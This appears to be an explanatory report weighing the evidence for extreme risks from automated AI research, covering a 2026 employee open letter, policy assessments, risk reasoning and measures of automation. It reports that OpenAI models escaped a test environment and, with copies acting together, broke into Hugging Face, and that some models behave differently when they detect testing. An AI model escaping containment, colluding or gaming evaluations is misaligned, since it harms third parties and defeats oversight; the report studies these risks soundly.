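# Can extreme risks from automated AI research be judged on existing evidence?

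## The claim and the terms it uses

Automated AI research is the use of artificial intelligence to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models (the frontier AI companies) already use these models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next generation. Several want to automate the whole process. Some researchers expect AI to improve much faster once that happens, perhaps faster than people can understand or control. Others see the practice as an ordinary extension of software tools, similar to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

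On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that it is hard to predict exactly how much this would speed up AI progress, and that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them. They added that competition puts pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and the number later passed 1,300.

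The letter drew attention partly because, a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some reporters read the letter as a demand to slow down immediately, including Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* for CNN. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more accurately that the signatories are not asking any company to slow down now, but want the means to do so if the need arises.

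The letter is limited evidence. Its signatories can see work inside the companies that outsiders cannot, but they are a self-selected group. They make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn. They also want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race down, while his colleague Dean Ball wrote that he does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary and wants a plan in case it is. The letter is also only a few short paragraphs long and gives no data to support its premises.

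Nine days later the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy institute, published an assessment, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It attributes three claims to the letter: frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, automating it would pose serious risks, and building the option to "pace" it is a good way to address those risks. The first claim is stronger than the original. The signatories wrote that companies *believe* they *could* be close, and did not write "fully".

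The first claim has empirical support, though real uncertainty remains. AI models are completing longer and longer programming tasks, and Anthropic has reported that its models achieve strong results on its own research problems. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that such data do not show when full automation will happen.

On the second claim, Fist and colleagues call the risks "hard to evaluate with existing evidence", but add that they "seem plausible assuming accelerated progress from automated AI R&D" and that policymakers should take them seriously. The support for this claim is mostly qualitative argument about how harm could occur. If dangerous capabilities arrive faster, defenders have less time to prepare, and a company's procedures for controlling its models may not keep up with them. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach give the argument some support, but nobody has measured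 the size of the risk.

The third claim also rests mainly on argument, and Fist and colleagues complain that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies. Their own version would move chips and staff away from the riskiest automated research once it crossed a threshold set in advance, and it might still allow much faster progress than today's. For now they recommend preparatory measures, chosen partly because little would be lost if the risk turned out to be small. They conclude that they cannot rule out the second and third claims. The same could be said of a great many claims about the future, so most of the case for acting has to come from the size of the possible harm and how little would be lost by taking the measures.

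### AI research and its automation

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes data collection, new training methods and better chips, when these improve AI. It excludes the use of AI in other sciences, such as drug discovery. The report came out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025.

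The work broadly consists of engineering and research taste. Engineering includes writing the code for experiments, keeping them running, fixing bugs, making training more efficient and assembling datasets. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Suppose a company suspects that training its next model on harder problems would improve the model's reasoning. Assembling the problems, writing and running the training code, and checking that a promising result isn't caused by a bug are all engineering. Deciding whether to pursue the idea ahead of twenty others that need the same chips takes research taste, as does deciding whether to drop it or try again after a disappointing first result.

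Toner and colleagues draw a similar line between the jobs of research engineer and research scientist, though the scientist's job involves more than taste, including making sense of unexpected results. They found AI most useful in engineering, especially coding. Engineering work is also easier for outsiders to check, since they can test whether a program runs and how fast, while it may take months to find out whether a model picked a good question.

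Automating AI research means using AI systems to do research work that people would otherwise do. At the lowest level of automation, AI systems assist people, as when a researcher asks a model to find a bug and then carries on. Under substantial automation, AI systems do most of the work, including deciding some of what to try, while people still direct or check it. Under full automation, AI systems drive the whole research process and need no human contributions.

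Both reports define the term in another way. Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research, and Fist and colleagues define it in nearly the same words. (Saif Khan co-wrote both reports, so their agreement on this and other points is not fully independent.) If only the uses of AI that accelerate research count as automation, nobody can sensibly ask whether automation accelerates research, which is one of the main questions in dispute. Measuring automation by the work that AI systems take over leaves that question open.

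### Acceleration, explosion and risk

Acceleration is a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with an earlier rate, so progress can be fast without accelerating. Several measures of AI capability grow exponentially, and the natural way to express their rate is the doubling time. If the longest programming task a model can manage doubles every six months, from one hour to two, then four, then eight, the gain in hours gets bigger each time, but progress is not accelerating. It would accelerate if the next doubling took four months and the one after that three.

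Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. In an intelligence explosion, that loop makes AI capabilities grow ever faster and far beyond the human level. In the classic statement of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than humans at all intellectual activities could also design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned this.

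A self-improvement loop does not have to lead to an explosion, although Good inferred one directly from a machine that can do AI research. If the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to some measure of capability, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the loop never stops but the total gain never reaches 20. For an explosion, later rounds have to add at least as much as earlier ones, in less and less time. Whether AI research behaves this way is an empirical question that the existence of the loop does not settle.

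Fist and colleagues use "serious risks" to mean scenarios that most people would regard as acute threats to national security or public safety, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological attacks. Extreme risks are the worst of these, namely mass casualties or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A cyberattack that closed a region's hospitals for a week would be a serious harm, but far less severe than losing control of AI.

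The signatories of the letter wrote only of "emerging risks". Mowshowitz quotes a criticism by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected that the public would take this to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories had in mind AI that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous, but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right because it let people with different fears sign. Such ambiguity is a reasonable way to collect signatures, but it makes the evidence harder to weigh. The Hugging Face breach is direct evidence that a model can escape a test environment and attack a company, but how much it bears on human extinction depends on several further assumptions.

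### The argument in four steps

With these terms, the case for government action has the following form:

1. AI research becomes substantially automated.
2. This automation speeds up AI progress.
3. Faster progress and weaker human oversight cause serious harm.
4. Governments should therefore act now.

The first three steps are predictions, and each has a different kind of evidence. IFP's favourable verdict on the letter's first claim supports only step 1. IFP paraphrases the letter as saying that the companies are close to full automation and that automation would be dangerous, which omits step 2, acceleration. The signatories had placed acceleration between those two claims and admitted that they could not predict how large it would be. Fist and colleagues reintroduce acceleration when they judge the risks.

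Step 4 follows from the other three only if we add premises about the downsides of acting and of delay. A person could accept the other three steps and still prefer to wait, because they expect better information to come in time or think early rules would do more damage than the risk. Participants in the CSET workshop broadly agreed that explosion scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now. They disagreed widely about how likely such scenarios are, and according to Toner and colleagues, new data may not bring the two sides together.

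### Why automation and acceleration are separate conditions

IFP's judgement of the risks applies only if automation accelerates progress. Fist and colleagues allow that full automation might only keep the current trend in capabilities going, and they mention two possible reasons.

One is diminishing returns, where each further gain takes more effort because researchers have used up the easier discoveries. Suppose that every doubling of capability requires twice the research effort of the doubling before. A company then has to double its effort over each period to stay on trend. It can do this for a while by hiring more people. When hiring can no longer keep up, automated researchers might supply the next few doublings of effort and keep capability on the same trend. Automation would then be very important, because progress would have slowed without it, but no one would observe any acceleration.

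The other reason is compute, the processing power that experiments and training runs use. An AI system might propose a thousand experiments overnight, but if the company's chips can run only fifty a week, progress depends on those fifty. Writing the code for the other 950 adds little, though a system with good research taste would get more from the same chips by picking a better fifty.

Toner and colleagues describe several models of the future in which the two conditions, automation and acceleration, are not both met. In one, the "fizzle", AI systems do a growing share of the research, but capabilities level off fairly early. In another, the "expanding pie", progress may be very rapid, but people remain central to the research because they keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress could also speed up for reasons that have little to do with automation, such as a surge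 of investment in chips. IFP's condition therefore requires both that progress accelerate and that automation cause the acceleration.

This affects what counts as evidence. A company's report that its models write most of its code is evidence about step 1. A faster rise in test scores would bear on step 2, but someone would still have to trace it to automation. Fist and colleagues find only limited evidence on whether today's partial automation is speeding up overall progress in AI capabilities.

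IFP's condition does not quite fit its own account of the dangers. Drawing on earlier research, Fist and colleagues name two routes from automation to harm: risks arrive sooner, and human oversight weakens. The first route requires acceleration by definition, but the second does not. If AI systems did nearly all the research at a company while progress continued at its present rate, the staff would probably still understand less about how the newest model was developed, and a model with harmful tendencies could still influence the design of its successor. Slower progress would give people more time to notice these problems, but some of the risk would remain. Someone who doubts step 2 therefore has good reason to discount the first route heavily, but less reason to discount the second.

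IFP claims that the harmful scenarios are plausible if a stated assumption holds. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is very unlikely, because a shortage of chips will hold AI to its present trend, can accept that claim, and so can someone who expects an explosion within two years. They disagree about how probable the assumption is, and IFP gives no figure for that.

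## What it takes to evaluate a risk that has never occurred

Insurers usually evaluate a risk from records of how often the harm has happened and how much it cost. No such records exist for the extreme risks of automated AI research, because AI has never caused mass casualties and nobody has irreversibly lost control of it. A judgement about these risks has to rest on arguments about how the harm could happen and on evidence about parts of that process. The Institute for Progress called these risks "plausible", which is stronger than "possible" and weaker than "probable".

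### Possible, plausible and probable

A scenario is possible if it is consistent with what people know, which is a very low bar. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) concede in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody can completely rule out disastrous effects from dropping a pencil. *Not* dropping it seems just as likely to be the fatal mistake. A plausible scenario needs a mechanism and at least some evidence that the mechanism could work in the real world. The pencil scenario is possible but not plausible, because no plausible mechanism leads from dropping a pencil to the end of the world.

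A scenario is probable, in the everyday sense, if it is more likely than not. A supervolcano eruption before 2100 is plausible because such eruptions have happened, but improbable because they are rare. The philosopher Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, contrasts this case with marine ice-cliff instability, a hypothetical process in which tall Antarctic ice cliffs collapse and raise the sea level. The evidence on this process is limited and conflicting, and scientists expect it to change a lot. Katzav argues that giving both events the same low probability would hide some of our ignorance. Geologists know roughly how rare supervolcano eruptions are, but nobody yet knows whether collapsing ice cliffs can add much to sea levels this century.

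The harms that IFP describes are more like the ice cliffs than the volcano, because they have a mechanism but no recorded frequency. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach support parts of that mechanism. IFP's verdict is therefore defensible, but it claims little, because a plausible scenario could have a probability of 30% or one in ten thousand.

For worst cases, the philosopher Gregor Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of scenario: those shown to be consistent with existing knowledge, those shown to be inconsistent with it, and those that nobody has established or ruled out. Another AI break-in at a company is an established possibility because one has already happened. An irreversible loss of control has still been neither established nor ruled out. A planner who considers only established possibilities will therefore see a very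 different worst case from one who considers everything that hasn't been ruled out, but the second planner also needs a way to dismiss the pencil example.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) explained why some probabilities are much better founded than others. Anyone can calculate the odds of a die from its symmetry. No such calculation gives the chance that a house will burn down, but insurers can estimate it from records of many similar houses. With enough cases, the loss becomes an ordinary cost. Champagne makers, for example, know that a fairly constant share of their bottles will burst, and they add the loss to the price. A manufacturer considering a large new factory can use neither method, because there are too few cases like his. He forms an estimate and an opinion about how good that estimate is.

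Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In his terms, the extreme risks of AI are uncertainties. He did not think the distinction was sharp, and he doubted that any case entirely lacks a basis for comparison. But he thought it misleading to treat a manufacturer's estimate of a "70% chance of success" as an objective probability.

Many statisticians would reply that a probability is a degree of belief, and that anyone who has to act on a belief already has a probability for it, whether or not they write it down. Stating the number at least makes it clear how far two people disagree, but it can also hide what the belief rests on. *Possibilistic forecast verification* gives the example of a statistician who has tossed a coin a hundred times and a pundit who knows nothing about two obscure teams. Both forecast 50:50, but one more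 toss would hardly change the statistician's mind, while one match report could change the pundit's completely. A "5% chance of AI catastrophe" is much more like the pundit's forecast than the statistician's, so people should expect it to change a great deal as evidence comes in.

### What could support an estimate

Observed frequencies are little help in judging an event that has never happened. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance of happening each year, and ten years have passed without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record rules out only annual chances above about 26%. Even that bound holds only if the years are alike, and no year so far has included fully automated AI research. Smaller accidents are more informative. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a theory of large disasters correctly predicts the small, common ones. A count of AI systems that break out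 of test environments could be useful in this way, but only with a theory of how small escapes relate to large ones.

Another approach is to find a reference class, meaning a group of similar past events. As Knight noted, people can always find one if they interpret "similar" loosely enough. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without catastrophe, but the arrival of a more capable group has often gone badly for a less capable one. Both comparisons have some merit, and they suggest very different probabilities. In Knight's example of a misleading comparison, American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population at home. This did not show that the Philippines were healthier, because the general population includes groups with very different death rates. A reference class is a good check on overconfidence, but it cannot show that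 automated AI research shares the features that made earlier cases turn out well or badly.

A tested causal model can allow scientists to estimate the risk of an event that has never occurred. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth because they can measure its path and the laws of motion are well tested. But a model can fail even when scientists understand the underlying theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues recount that the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

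Climate science has a related problem. In about 2010, leading models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic's main current system only with roughly ten times the fresh water that scientists thought had caused past collapses. Katzav argues that nobody could work out what this error implied for the models' forecasts, because the models themselves were the main tool for answering such questions. Models of automated AI research are in an even weaker position because there is no past episode to compare them with. They can show which assumptions would lead to an intelligence explosion, but Betz (2016) points out in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* that a model with unrealistic assumptions does not prove that its results are even possible.

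Extrapolating a trend at least gives an estimate of when AI could automate AI research. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in a simple forecast cited by the Institute for Progress that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Such a forecast is useful for planning if whatever drove the trend continues, but it covers only automation, the first step of the argument. A trend in completed tasks cannot show how a company will respond when it notices that its models are misbehaving, or whether its safeguards will hold.

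That leaves expert judgement. Betz uses the term "guru fallacy" for treating experts' numbers as reliable probabilities without evidence that the experts are good at that particular question. In one of the climate studies he discusses, the experts' answers broke the basic rules of probability. Knight was more optimistic, and thought people can often tell from someone's record how good their judgement is. But a good record of predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting catastrophes, where nobody has a record.

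The share of experts or scenarios that support an outcome is not its probability. Betz criticises a study of 162 energy scenarios for inferring that some renewable sources are "more likely" to be important than others. The scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures, and there was no reason to think them all equally likely. Similarly, if 60% of AI researchers call an intelligence explosion plausible, that does not make its probability 60%, and their agreement is weaker evidence if they have all read the same few papers. Experts are more useful for suggesting mechanisms and finding mistakes in arguments than for supplying a final probability.

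### Test results and effects in the world

Much of the direct evidence on AI risk comes from tests of models before release. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that tests often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. The roadmap mentions two causes. Models can get inflated scores, and test environments can differ from the settings where people use the models. Some problems may appear only in use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that relies on outdated information, which a test before release may not reveal.

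Some models can also now tell whether they are in a test or in real use and behave differently, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. No simple discount will correct the results, because inflated scores make models look more capable than they are, while good behaviour reserved for tests makes them look safer.

A test of ability also covers only part of what it takes to cause harm. The Institute for Progress cites research in which models did much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. This suggests that getting expert advice is becoming less of an obstacle for an attacker. But the questions did not test whether an attacker could obtain materials, carry out the practical work or avoid discovery.

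Real incidents can fill some of the gaps in the evidence. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the evidence on collusion between AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as limited. According to IFP, several copies of OpenAI's models acted together to carry out the Hugging Face breach in July. This established that such cooperation can happen in practice, though one incident is a poor guide to how often it will.

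### Multiplying the steps

Since no single piece of evidence covers the whole path from automation to disaster, it helps to estimate each part separately. A conditional estimate is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The notation P(B | A) means the probability of B given A. For the route that IFP's condition describes, the calculation is:

P(automation, acceleration and extreme harm) = P(automation) × P(acceleration | automation) × P(extreme harm | automation and acceleration)

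Here "acceleration" means acceleration caused by automation. The numbers below are invented, and both columns cover the same period, such as the years up to 2040.

| Step | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Substantial automation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Acceleration, given automation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Extreme harm, given both | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| All three | 2% | 0.01% | 200 |

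Present evidence doesn't rule out either set of inputs, yet the results differ by a factor of 200. A 2% chance of a disaster on this scale would justify a major national effort, while many people would consider a 0.01% chance much less urgent. The table also shows that even if automation and acceleration both became undeniable, the two estimates of harm would still differ by a factor of ten.

The multiplication is easy to get wrong because each later estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone who holds the higher estimates gives automation a 0.5 chance and acceleration a 0.4 chance if automation comes, which makes the overall chance of acceleration 0.2. If they then multiply 0.5 by 0.2 instead of 0.4, they count their doubt about automation twice, and their final answer drops from 2% to 1%. Such errors do more damage in longer lists of steps. Ten conditions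 that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only an 11% chance of all being met, so anyone who wants a small number can get one by adding conditions and ignoring that some have substitutes.

The product also leaves out the other route to harm, weaker human oversight, which does not require acceleration. If automation without acceleration is a fifth as likely to lead to extreme harm as automation with it, the higher total rises from 2% to 2.6%, while the lower total nearly triples, from 0.01% to 0.028%. Routes unrelated to automated research, such as an attacker's misuse of an ordinary model, would also add to the total risk from AI, though a policy aimed at automated research might not reduce them.

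### When the argument itself may be wrong

All of these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. The central point of Ord and colleagues is that an expert's estimate is really the probability of a disaster *if the expert's argument is correct*. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In the paper's main example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. Multiplying the reader's two estimates gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes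 from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the US. The study used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far larger than the risk the study had calculated.

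After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, found a flaw in the safety case. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The reassuring conclusion held up despite the flaw, which is why P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, needs its own estimate and should not be assumed to be high.

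Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone argues that a shortage of chips and diminishing returns make an AI catastrophe a one in a million event. If there is a 10% chance that this reassuring argument is unsound, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. The same formula applies to alarming arguments. If someone derives a 95% chance of catastrophe from the claim that an intelligence explosion would be uncontrollable, but there is a 40% chance that the argument is unsound and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability falls to 59%. The formula pulls every estimate towards what a person would believe without the argument. If the argument is solid, this matters most for extreme estimates, but most arguments about AI catastrophe are so untested that even moderate estimates could change a lot.

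One weakness of the formula is that P(X | not A) is usually the hardest number to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. Two people who agree that an argument is shaky may still disagree widely about the danger if it fails. The formula can't resolve that disagreement, but it makes the disagreement harder to hide behind a precise calculation. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper, and calculate that even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, the one in a billion estimate should still rise about a hundredfold.

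Several independent arguments can reduce the problem. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, argued that any microscopic black holes it made would evaporate. It added that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario requires, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of very dense stars would still limit how fast such black holes could grow. For all three arguments to fail, physicists would have to be wrong in several different ways. (One of the study's authors went further in a talk and spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No argument by human beings is reliable enough to justify that as an overall probability.)

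The two reassuring arguments about AI are less independent than they look, because an AI system with excellent research taste could undermine both. It might find good ideas that people had missed and also make better use of scarce chips.

### Should people ignore a claim they cannot evaluate?

Governments can't prepare for every claim that nobody can evaluate, so sceptics have some reason to say they should ignore this risk until someone can measure it. But ignoring a risk in practice means treating its probability as roughly zero, and that estimate needs support like any other.

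Betz describes a case where this went wrong. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a range for future sea-level rise based entirely on climate models. Scientists already knew that those models did not represent melting polar ice sheets, an important cause of higher seas. The models therefore could not have produced evidence of larger rises, and the range left those rises out. The panel later added upper limits that did not depend only on the models.

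What matters is whether evidence would have turned up if the danger were real. The likelihood ratio expresses this as how many times more probable an observation E is under one hypothesis, H₁, than under another, H₂:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Suppose a scan detects 90% of tumours and never gives a false alarm. A clear result has a 10% chance if the patient has a tumour and a 100% chance if not, so the ratio of the two chances is 0.1 and the result is very reassuring. If the doctor scans the wrong part of the body, a clear result is equally likely with or without a tumour, so the ratio is 1 and the patient learns nothing from it.

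The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that fully automated AI research is safe, because such research does not exist yet and could not have caused a catastrophe whether or not it is dangerous. Several years of fully automated research without serious trouble would be much better evidence. The absence of smaller warning signs would also have counted against the danger, at least against versions in which models gradually become harder to control, but the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents have made that argument harder to use.

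The Institute for Progress also uses milder wording than the sceptic. It says "hard to evaluate with existing evidence", not impossible, and partly blames a lack of research and policymakers' limited ability to measure what is happening. More research could improve both. Supporters of the precautionary principle and of ordinary cost-benefit analysis disagree on the separate question of how much a government should do in the meantime.

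The sceptic's objection is strongest against people who accept no evidence against their fears. If they treat every AI accident as evidence of danger, they cannot also treat a long period without accidents as evidence that the systems are hiding their intentions. If accidents are more likely when AI is dangerous, a long period without them must lower the estimate of the danger at least a little.

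## How much of AI research is automated

The first step of the argument, that AI research becomes substantially automated, has more direct evidence than the later steps. Companies publish figures on how much of their code AI writes, and researchers have tested models on research tasks. But each of these measures covers only part of AI research, and automation has gone much further in some parts than in others.

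### A ladder of research tasks

Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research on a ladder with four rungs, roughly in order of how hard they look to automate:

1. Software and hardware engineering, such as coding, debugging and managing clusters of chips.
2. Conducting experiments, from implementation to data gathering and analysis.
3. Ideation, which means proposing experiments and working out what to conclude from them.
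4. Strategy and leadership, which means choosing a direction, setting priorities and coordinating whole research campaigns.

The lower two rungs are mostly the work of research engineers, and the upper two require research taste. The rungs overlap somewhat, since designing a large software system can be harder than running a simple experiment.

In January 2026 there were several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the first rung and a few for the second. Toner and colleagues knew of none for the third or fourth. A realistic test of research strategy would need a working laboratory's code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep these materials secret, and models may already have trained on any that are public. The answers are also hard to score because experts disagree about which research directions are good.

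Since then, Anthropic has tested whether its models can pick a better next step than a researcher, and has given AI agents an open research problem to work on from start to finish. These studies help fill the gap, but they cover few cases and mainly concern the third rung. They are not yet benchmarks that anyone can run on each new model to track progress.

This gap is serious because full automation requires all four rungs. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little sign of progress on the upper rungs until shortly before full automation. As a partial workaround, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one rung to the next. This would give some warning only if the last rung is not much harder than the ones below it.

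### Writing the code

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding tool Claude Code. The 80% figure is fairly conservative, because Anthropic counts only lines that reached production and that it can trace to Claude, and the remaining code includes some files that other software generated. Estimates of 90% or more from Anthropic's leaders also count scripts and experimental code. At Google, AI generates about half of new code, according to figures its parent company, Alphabet, gave in 2026. The two companies may count differently, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

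These shares measure how much code AI wrote, but not who decided what the code should do. They can also rise without AI taking over any existing work. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, and then a model adds 400 lines a day that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the people still write as much as before.

In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says that such work wouldn't have happened without AI. But models have also replaced human coding there, and one employee reported writing no code for about five months.

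Better evidence of automation comes from how often people can hand over a task and get back a working result. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. However, the success rates are limited as evidence because another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes over time.

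Public benchmarks show similar progress, but some are no longer useful. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix software given a real bug report. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the widely used "Verified" version had stopped being a good measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

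### Time horizons

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model may finish much sooner. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, according to figures collected in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR then found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

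Anthropic puts the recent doubling time for horizons at roughly four months. The Institute for Progress wrote in August 2026 that they double roughly every seven months, but that was the earlier trend and already out of date. Toner and colleagues think that high degrees of automation will probably require AI to complete tasks that take people several months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is five doublings from 16 hours. Models would reach that around the end of 2027 if horizons double every four months, or in early 2029 if they double every seven.

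However, recent measurements are too noisy to support precise dates. METR can find a model's limit only with tasks that the model fails, and the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee therefore concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, so its 16-hour figure is a lower bound.

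A 50% success rate is also a lenient standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. These figures come from an older version of METR's tasks. If a project needs four tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and nobody catches the failures, the project succeeds about 6% of the time. A person who checks each step and asks the model to try again can do far better, but the project then depends on that person.

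The other limitation is that METR's tasks are, as Lee points out, well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Research is often what Toner and colleagues call "messy". The goal may be vague or change along the way, the work may depend on others, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. A 16-hour horizon on METR's software tasks may therefore correspond to a much shorter one on messy research.

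### Running experiments

The most striking result on the second rung comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. The company gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

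At 52x, a run that took 52 minutes would take one. This does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, and the company warns against reading the number that way. The possible gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The more useful finding is that newer models do far better than older ones on the same task, and better than a skilled person does in a working day.

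The test is unusually well suited to automation because Anthropic fixes the goal in advance and the model can measure its own progress within minutes. An experiment on whether a new training method makes models more honest would be harder, because the researcher would first have to decide how to measure honesty and might not trust the result.

Models have also become good at repeating other people's experiments. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Researchers need this skill, but reproducing a paper doesn't require choosing the question or the method.

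Automation on this rung also includes routine work that gets less attention. Companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, tasks that once required human judgement. Toner and colleagues report that an employee at one frontier company told the CSET workshop he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Such accounts are informal, but they suggest that counting only code would miss some of the automation.

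### Forming ideas

The Institute for Progress cites an Anthropic study as evidence that AI is improving at research taste. In that study, AI agents beat two human researchers by 97% to 23%. The Institute calls these figures performance improvements, but they measure something more specific.

The study was about an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic set the floor at the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling at the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap between them that it recovers. If the floor were 60 points on some test and the ceiling 80, a method that recovered 23% of the gap would reach 64.6 points, and one that recovered 97% would reach 79.4.

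The agents designed every experiment themselves. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. This is evidence about the third rung, because proposing experiments is part of ideation. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also spent 800 hours in total and about $18,000 on compute, while the two researchers worked for about a week. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long. The comparison is fair for a company that wants results quickly, but it is weaker evidence of whose ideas were better, because many mediocre ideas can beat a few good ones when there is a clear score to aim at.

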